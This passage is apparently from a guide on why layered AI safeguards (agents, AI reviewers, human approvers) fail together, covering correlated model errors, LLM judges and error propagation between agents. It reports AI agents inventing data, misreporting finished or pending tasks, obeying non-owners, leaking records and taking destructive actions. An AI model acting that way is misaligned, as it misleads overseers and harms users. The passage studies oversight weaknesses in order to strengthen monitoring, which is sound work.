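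AI reviewers have no comparable record, and a β borrowed from diesel generators would be a guess, so the ticket company would have to measure its own. Suppose it sends 400 planted bad changes past all three safeguards. Each safeguard misses 40, and all three miss the same five. If the safeguards failed independently, the expected number missed by all three would be less than one. Solving the formula gives a β of about 0.12, but because five is a small count, the true β could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.29.

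### Twenty-seven versions of one program

People who work separately can make the same mistake, though the reason is less obvious than why a flood can stop several machines. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams wouldn't do this. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. (Leveson later developed STPA.) Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results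 with those of a trusted version.

The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

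The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. In one, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

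Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem small, and said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. They also cited a later experiment led by NASA, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's. The failures in that experiment were not independent either.

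More testing might not have helped much either. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. One plausible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Knight and Leveson's critics had a better case when they argued that voting is useful. In the pair's data, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among three would have failed on only about one input in a million, some 40 times less often than it did. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures thirtyfold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that nobody should rely on voting for extreme reliability, not that it was useless.

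US aviation rules, as engineers apply them in practice, allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when failure rates must be this low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

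### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They had 23 models each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 opening tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

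Changing the programming language made almost no difference to which inputs caused joint failures. Shape of Code reports that at least two programs in the same language failed on 426 inputs for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all the programs, there were only 429 inputs on which at least two failed, so at least 416 must have caused joint failures in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as the cause in their own experiment. The ticket site's written policy on what counts as a safe setting is similar to a specification. If the policy is wrong about sales, the agent, the reviewing model and the approver can all follow it and let the same bad change through.

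Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the remaining failures all came from fewer than a third of the groups. An engineer choosing three programs would not know beforehand whether theirs was one of them.

### How often different language models make the same mistake

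The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the models' developers and other shared features.

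Random guessing is a weak baseline for how often two models agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for a different problem, which is that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, called CAPA, has the form

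κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and found that similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

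Those models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones as judges that choose the better of two responses. They converted the correlation between errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

On 400 pairs of responses, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
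|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, one prompt each | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these larger models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six plus the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose two models review changes to the ticket site, each misses one bad change in ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both would miss about 6% of bad changes. The second reviewer would catch only four in ten of the bad changes that the first one missed, instead of the nine in ten it would catch if their errors were independent.

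Part of the correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. When a label is wrong, three excellent judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. These cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges make fewer real ones, so bad labels could also produce some of the apparent rise in correlation as judges become more capable. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among their weaker judges barely changed. But those judges make so many real errors that this result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

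Other studies report less overlap. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three models looked for flawed steps in chains of reasoning, and the steps they missed differed enough that combining the models could raise detection above 98%. However, one of the three also raised false alarms on about 30% of the sound chains.

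A small overlap doesn't prove independence. If two models each err on 10% of cases, chance alone would make both wrong in about 5% of the cases where at least one errs. If each errs on 30%, that figure rises to about 18%. An overlap of 16% could therefore be three times what chance predicts or no more than chance, depending on the error rates. The studies do show that the overlap varies greatly with the task, so the ticket company can't take its β from a leaderboard.

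### When one model checks another

Shared errors get past safeguards and also distort measured error rates. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

Goel and colleagues compared the scores given by nine judge models with how similar each judge was to the model it was scoring. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

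Judges of different types can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters and similar training may explain some of this overlap.

This is another reason for the ticket company not to rely on planted faults alone when it measures its reviewing model. The agent's own faults are the ones a similar model is most likely to overlook, so the miss rate in use could be much higher than in the test. Bad changes that the agent actually proposed in the past make a better test, provided a person, not an AI model, judged them to be bad.

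### Voting among agents

On the ticket site, any one safeguard can stop a change. If three reviewers decided by majority vote instead, a bad change would pass whenever at least two of them missed it, which happens about one time in 36 if each misses one in ten independently. But voting produces fewer false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 4,900 good changes a year, independent vetoes would block about 700 of them, while a majority vote would block about 36.

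Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models. At least one was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

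Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) designed a system around voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*, named after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. The system divides a task into small actions and gives each action to five agents that run on inexpensive models. It groups the answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. If no answer has enough support, it adds agents, up to 13.

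Patel and colleagues assume that the agents' errors are independent and that agents who are wrong seldom agree. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is then

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or 0.116%. For work on invoices, support tickets and contracts, they report an error rate of 0.11% with five agents and 3.4 per million with up to 13, which they describe as 14,700 times better than a single agent.

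These figures look like calculations rather than measurements. According to an appendix, they follow from the formula, and the paper doesn't report how many actions were tested. By the rule of three, showing a rate as low as 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without an error. The headline figure also doesn't match the formula, which gives about one error per million for 13 agents.

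The rule for adding agents is another weakness. As written, it accepts any answer that gets three of the first five votes. In a yes-or-no decision, one answer always gets at least three, so the system would never add agents and the error rate would stay at 0.116%.

The paper also contains a formula for correlated errors, which has the same form as the beta-factor model:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (error rate of one agent).

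Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families. The second term of their formula is then 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, however many agents vote. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the Six Sigma standard. They say the design tolerates correlations up to about 0.99, but at 0.99 the formula allows an error rate of nearly 5%, about the same as a single agent's. With 13 agents, the formula guarantees the standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

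The design could still be useful. At a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives 0.5% with five agents, a tenfold improvement over one agent. Increasing the number to 13 lowers the result only to 0.4%.

Some older systems compare answers without voting. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely by other means. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. The ticket site also has a safe option, which is to leave the settings alone. Comparison catches every error that only one program makes, but it can't catch an error that both make.

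### Different models

Using a different model as the reviewer is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested it on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is small, and even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

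Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that choosing models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Gemini models. The correlation between leading and small models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges, but they were wrong so often that the combined vote on these pairs was slightly less accurate than the vote of the three best models. On a second set of pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

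### Different information

A second approach is to give the reviewer evidence that the agent did not use. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that independent judges who read the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures, but they did not test how many such judges would catch.

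In another reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A second model that read only those reports would have had no sign of the mistake, but checking the list of users would have exposed it.

Taking information away from the reviewer seems to help less. In Song's experiment, a fresh copy of the model that could not see the original conversation scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than the model did when reviewing within that conversation, on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the ticket site, showing the reviewing model the database's load during the last sale is probably more useful than hiding the agent's explanation from it.

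### Checks without AI, and physical limits

An ordinary program can reject any waiting time below a fixed minimum, or replay the traffic from last year's sale on a copy of the site. It doesn't share a language model's training, so it should share fewer of its failures. It can still rely on the same flawed specification as the agent, just as the programs that Ron and colleagues tested relied on one that was ambiguous in places. If the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions also chose the minimum and forgot about sales, the check will pass the same bad change. Nobody has yet measured how much such checks lower β for AI agents. The direct evidence is more like Doshi and colleagues' calendar example, where fixed rules outside the agent removed every leak in a formal model.

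Physical limits reduce the damage when every safeguard fails. The ticket company could apply each change to one server in 50 and wait until that server has been through a busy period before applying it to the rest. A harmful change that got past all three safeguards would then affect only about 2% of customers at first, even if the estimate of β was wrong. With β at 0.1, about one such change a year would still get through.

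Physical differences between the parts can also keep one cause from disabling them all. At Fukushima, the generator that kept running was cooled by air, while most of the others needed seawater pumps that the tsunami wrecked. Limiting a change to one part contains the damage only if the parts are separate. If all 50 servers use one database, a bad setting on a single server can overload the database for all of them, so the company would also need to limit how many requests each server can send it.

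## Measuring how errors spread between AI agents

Two AI models can make the same mistake without communicating. In a multi-agent system, where AI agents pass information or instructions to one another, one component's mistake can also spread to others that treat it as correct input. This is called error propagation. Suppose the ticket site's agent shortens the waiting time and writes that the new setting is safe during sales, although nobody has tested it in a sale. The reviewing model reads this claim and passes the change, and the approver reads the review and approves it.

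To project the risk, a company needs to know how often an agent accepts a mistake from the one before it and how often a later agent catches it.

### What goes wrong

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the first large study of these failures, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). They analysed more than 1,600 execution traces, which record what each agent wrote and did, from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

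| Group | What it covers | A possible case on the ticket site |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ambiguous specifications, unclear roles, missing constraints | Nobody has told the reviewing model to consider sales |
| Misalignment between agents | Communication breakdowns, conflicting objectives, different versions of the facts | The reviewing model assesses an older version of the change |
| Verification | Missing or inadequate checks | The reviewing model checks a change's format but not its effect |

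Three people independently labelled 15 of the traces, with an agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model as a judge to label traces in large numbers. Such judges are less dependable on fine distinctions. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, the models sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed. It also found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so a company that counts only crashes will miss many failures.

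Rare types of failure take a lot of data to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the detailed types on average, and it took about 2,000 runs to find 99% of them. The rarest included misreading a tool's output and refusing to revise an answer. These percentages are too high because they leave out any type of failure that never occurred in the 3,211 runs.

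Cemri and colleagues, quoted by Patel and colleagues, argue that better models alone will not remove all these failures, since a badly organised group of capable people can fail too. Their argument relies on an analogy rather than a test. MAST works well as a checklist for the ticket company, but the company still has to measure which of the 14 failures its system is most likely to have, because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* points out, nobody can tell this from the design alone.

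### Whether an error spread or the task was hard

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured errors at each step of a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic saw both and gave the final answer. Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school exams. A "repair" meant an agent corrected the previous agent's wrong answer, and a "harm" meant it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

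Citing this study, Reid and colleagues report that a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Barrak's repair rates are only 1% to 10%, but they appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that the previous agent had answered correctly. On the exam questions, GPT-4o as planner got 213 of 526 wrong, yet only 84 of the final answers were wrong. The later agents must therefore have corrected at least 129 of the 213 errors, or 61%.

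It is also unsurprising that the first answer predicts the last, because all three agents answer the same question. Each agent can get a hard question wrong on its own, and the result looks just like an error that spread.

Barrak's largest reported gain has a similar problem. Three Claude agents answered 61% of the coding questions correctly in a simple chain and 98% in a chain with structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed format. But in the structured chains, the first agent's answers were already 96% correct before any handoff. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the handoffs, perhaps the way the first agent received the question.

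To separate errors that spread between agents from errors caused by a hard task, a tester has to change the message and keep the task the same. The ticket company could show its reviewing model the same bad changes under three conditions: alone, with an accurate account of each change, and with a mistaken one. Suppose the model misses 10% of the changes when it sees them alone, 6% with accurate accounts and 30% with mistaken ones. The mistaken accounts would then have raised its miss rate by 20 percentage points compared with seeing the changes alone.

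These figures can go straight into the event tree. If half of all bad changes arrive with a mistaken account, the reviewing model misses 18% of them. Suppose the approver, reassured by a favourable review, then misses 40% of those, and the rollback still misses one in ten. The chance that a bad change gets past all three is

0.18 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0072,

or 0.72 harmful changes a year instead of the original projection of 0.1. Part of the 40% may reflect changes that are simply hard to judge. The company could find out how much by hiding the review from the approver in some of the tests.

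### Predicting failure before the agents start

Ideally, the company would have a forecast before it connected any agents. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, make one from the agents' role descriptions, the task and a map of who sends messages to whom. Their method, HalluProp, estimates the chance πᵢ that agent *i* makes a mistake by itself, which is higher when its role suits the task poorly. It also estimates the chance *t*ⱼᵢ that a mistake by agent *j* carries over to agent *i*. The total risk for agent *i* is then

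*h*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 − *t*ⱼᵢ *h*ⱼ),

where Πⱼ means multiplying over every agent *j* that sends messages to *i*. In other words, an agent gives a correct answer only if it makes no mistake of its own and takes over none from the others.

Suppose the ticket site's agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake, the reviewing model has a 10% chance of making one of its own, and 60% of the agent's mistakes carry over to the reviewing model. Its total chance of making a mistake is then 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.05), or 12.7%.

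The formula can overestimate the risk when agents reply to each other. If the reviewing model's mistakes also carry over to the agent 60% of the time, one pass of the calculation gives 10.7% for the agent and 12.7% for the reviewing model, which is correct under the formula's assumptions. Lin and colleagues repeat the calculation so that mistakes can travel further, and after three passes the figures rise to 14.0% and 16.6%. They rise because the agent's own mistake comes back from the reviewing model and the formula counts it as a new one. Training can offset this by lowering the estimates of *t*, but those estimates then no longer measure how often mistakes carry over.

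Lin and colleagues tested HalluProp with four older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, in teams of three to seven agents. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen agent that went wrong than to one that did not. HalluProp averaged 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On GPT-3.5-turbo, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.67 when it ignored carry-over between agents.

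Lin and colleagues also used the forecasts to pick the riskiest agent and give it a more cautious role description. The systems then averaged 67.6% accuracy, compared with 63.5% under the best rival method, which has to wait until the agents have run. However, some of the role descriptions in the tests were deliberately irrelevant or misleading, and HalluProp may have done well partly by spotting those. It would have fewer such clues in a company that writes sensible descriptions.

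### A model of contagion

HalluProp gives one risk per agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, instead follow a single false claim from round to round, much as epidemiologists follow an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))].

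Here β is the chance that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The first part of the formula covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers new adopters. For example, if an agent reads three others, each 20% likely to have adopted the claim, and β is 0.5, its chance of picking up the claim in that round is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

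While few agents have the claim, each round multiplies its spread by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). *A* is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(*A*), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. The claim should therefore take off if

βρ(*A*) > δ.

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network shape. The network's shape determines each value of ρ(*A*) below.

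| Shape | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with every message passing through a hub | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The fitted curves followed the observed ones closely, but the condition for spread fails for the chain. A one-way chain has no feedback, so ρ(*A*) is zero and the condition predicts that the claim will not spread. It reached 92% of the agents, because each one passed it to the next. The full equation does not have this problem, but a company that relied on the condition would greatly underestimate the risk in a chain such as the ticket site's review process.

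The codeword was meaningless, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and the low values of δ are weak evidence of how often agents correct real errors. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a believable claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source. They placed it in the first agent's instructions in six popular frameworks. Every agent adopted the claim in five frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though some teams included a reviewer.

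That result probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes spread, since models usually give their standing instructions more weight than messages from other agents. When Xie and colleagues inserted plainly worded false claims as ordinary messages, in almost every setting few of the claims reached the final result.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They report that agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated output when someone intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds at step 6. But this number measures how much work someone would have to check or redo, which would rise with delay even if correction stayed just as easy.

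### Scoring a finished run

In both of these models, a sender's mistake can only raise the receiver's risk. A good reviewer might instead notice the mistake and become more careful. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for both possibilities. They calculate the risk *r*ᵥ that agent *v* is wrong from the risk *r*ₚ of each agent *p* that sends it messages:

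*r*ᵥ = σ( *b*ᵥ + Σₚ [ (1 − *r*ₚ) *c*ₚᵥ + *r*ₚ *w*ₚᵥ ] ).

The starting score *b*ᵥ reflects how uncertain the receiver seems, judged for example by its stated confidence. The number *c*ₚᵥ is the effect of the exchange if the sender is correct, and *w*ₚᵥ is the effect if the sender is wrong. A small trained network computes both from the question, the two agents' roles and what both agents wrote. A negative *w* means the receiver seems to have caught the sender's mistake. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. The calculation starts with agents that receive no messages and works along the chain, using each result to calculate the next.

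For example, suppose the reviewing model's starting score is −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. Its review repeats the agent's account, so *c* is −0.5 and *w* is 2.5. If the agent's own risk is 2%, the total is −2.64 and the reviewing model's risk is about 7%. If the agent's risk is 50%, the total is −1.2 and the reviewing model's risk is 23%.

The 23% estimate is too low under the method's own assumptions. The reviewing model's risk would be 6% if the agent were right and 57% if it were wrong, which averages 32%. Ganguly and colleagues average the scores before converting them to a probability because this is much faster when an agent has many senders. When all the risks are below 50%, this shortcut never overestimates the risk and usually underestimates it, although training can partly compensate.

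Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on three arrangements of four agents: a chain, a fully connected group, and a hierarchy in which one agent summarises the work of independent specialists. The agents ran on small Qwen3 models and answered maths, medical or general questions. The method's AUROC was on average about 0.05 higher than that of a method that uses only the final agent's text. Passing risk along the whole chain, instead of using only the last sender, raised the AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

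These gains are modest, and an older method, in which mistakes can only add risk, sometimes did better. With the largest model and the most informative measure of uncertainty, the older method did better in five of six comparisons on the maths and medical questions, mostly by small margins. The learned effects are also hard to interpret. In the hierarchy, predictions improved when Ganguly and colleagues swapped the labels for correct and wrong senders. Extra training fixed the labels but barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

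The method needs the receiver's output, so it can't forecast a run that hasn't happened. The ticket company could use it to choose which finished reviews a person should check again. AUROC measures only whether risky cases rank above safe ones, so a score of 23% does not mean that 23% of cases with that score go wrong. The company would have to compare the scores with actual error rates before using them in an event tree.

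### What network shape changes

Network shape affects how fast an error spreads, but where the error starts can matter more. In Xie and colleagues' tests of the six frameworks, a false claim moved down chains one agent at a time. In star-shaped networks, it jumped to everyone once the hub adopted it. In two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other. The hub can stop a worker's mistake from spreading.

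The evidence on fully connected groups is less consistent. They were relatively slow to spread the codeword, but in the framework tests a false claim reached every agent within three messages. Frameworks with the same shape can also produce different results. When Xie and colleagues planted false claims written to look credible, the claim reached the final result in 42% of runs in one star-shaped framework and almost all runs in another. The way a framework selects and repeats messages evidently matters too.

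Lin and colleagues found that HalluProp predicted errors about equally well in stars, chains, hierarchies and random networks. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' findings, because a method can predict errors equally well in two networks even if errors spread much faster in one of them. HalluProp's score on GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 0.85 to 0.72 without information about how many links each agent had, which suggests that the network's shape does matter.

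All these networks were small, with at most seven agents. For the ticket site, the safest use of the results is to check most carefully the message that most other parts rely on, which is the agent's account of its change.

### Failures at the boundaries between roles

The errors described so far are wrong answers or false claims, but agents in a business can also cause harm when each one stays within its own rules. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 risks that arise where roles meet and tests five of them in small simulated workplaces. The tests used ten models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 1,158 runs.

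| Situation | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Five service roles compensate the same customer | Together they exceed the company's limit | 47 of 60 runs |
| A reviewer investigates an incident after someone wrongly blames a supplier | The reviewer blames the supplier too | 20% if the claim comes from a vice-president with power over the reviewer, 1.7% if it comes from an intern |
| A discount request passes through several roles | The customer receives a false statement about its status | 38 of 150 runs |
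| An agent asks a specialist for restricted records | Someone without permission receives them | 70 of 90 runs |
| A contract needs review | It goes to a reviewer without the relevant policy | 149 of 240 runs |

In the compensation case, the failure comes entirely from how the roles interact. Each payment can be within the limit for the role that makes it, so testing each role separately would find nothing wrong.

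The discount case shows how a statement can change as it is passed along. In one run, a finance manager leaned towards approving an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not decided. A summary left out that qualification, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. Using their auditing model, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 traces from the MAST collection, where later agents repeatedly stated as fact what an earlier agent had presented as uncertain.

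Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs as one of the best ways to prevent such errors. In the discount runs, however, the first error in the decision's status most often appeared in a structured field of the customer database. A fixed field prevents vague wording, but it may also force an undecided question into a definite category. The ticket company's form for changes should therefore include an option such as "not tested during a sale".

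Ma and colleagues designed these workplaces to make the failures possible and easy to see, so the percentages don't measure how often the failures happen in real companies. But switching models doesn't seem to be a reliable fix, since four of the five failures occurred with all ten models and no model was safest on every test.

Changing the workflow helped more. After repairs such as carrying the original requester's permissions through to the specialist, the targeted failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. But each repair had only 20 runs with one model, and even a repair with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14%. The auditing model also reported 30 other problems in the repaired systems.

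*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less controlled test. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Some researchers used the agents normally and others tried to make them fail. The resulting eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, revealed sensitive information or took destructive actions. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another, and several agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. The cases don't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which ones to describe.

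An error can also spread without any message. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked a Claude model to look up the list, and the Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error.

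### When another agent helps

Adding an agent gives errors another place to start, but it also gives the system another chance to catch them. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before a reviewer sees them. If the reviewer corrects a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, the new error rate is

*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones. If 40% of answers start out wrong, the reviewer cuts that to about 21%. If 2% start out wrong, the rate stays at about 2%, and below that the reviewer adds more errors than it fixes. Barrak's results fit this pattern. Later agents corrected most of GPT-4o's many mistakes on the exam questions, but two extra Gemini agents brought no visible gain on coding questions that Gemini already answered correctly 99% of the time.

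The ticket site's reviewing model can block a change but can't rewrite it. Wrongly blocking a good change therefore causes a delay rather than a new error, so the model can be worth keeping even when bad changes are rare.

Later steps often catch errors. In Ma and colleagues' discount workflow, 60 of the 96 errors that appeared during handoffs were stopped before they reached the customer. In the contract workflow, only 6 of 240 runs went wrong at every stage through to approval. Counting every internal mistake as a system failure would therefore overestimate the risk.

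With the restricted records, however, specialists improperly disclosed information 73 times, and the next agent passed it on 70 times. The specialists could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but none did in any of the 90 runs. An extra agent that only relays messages is not a safeguard, even if it appears as a separate step in the diagram.

A reviewer also needs the power to block the errors it finds. Xie and colleagues built a monitor that breaks messages into separate claims, checks them and sends false ones back for correction. Its strictest version kept false claims out of the final result in 94% of runs. When the monitor could detect false claims but not block them, the final result was free of them in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no monitor. The strictest version used about 58,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) for each successful run, so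 full checking can take a lot of computation.

### From errors to harm

Most of these measurements use short questions with known answers. That makes errors easy to count, but it leaves out much of what happens on a live system, where an agent may work for hours and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The figures also go out of date quickly. In Barrak's study, GPT-4o's first answers to the exam questions were wrong 40% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7%, and newer models have since overtaken both. A newer model may make fewer mistakes but present them more convincingly, so the company has to measure again how often the next agent accepts them.

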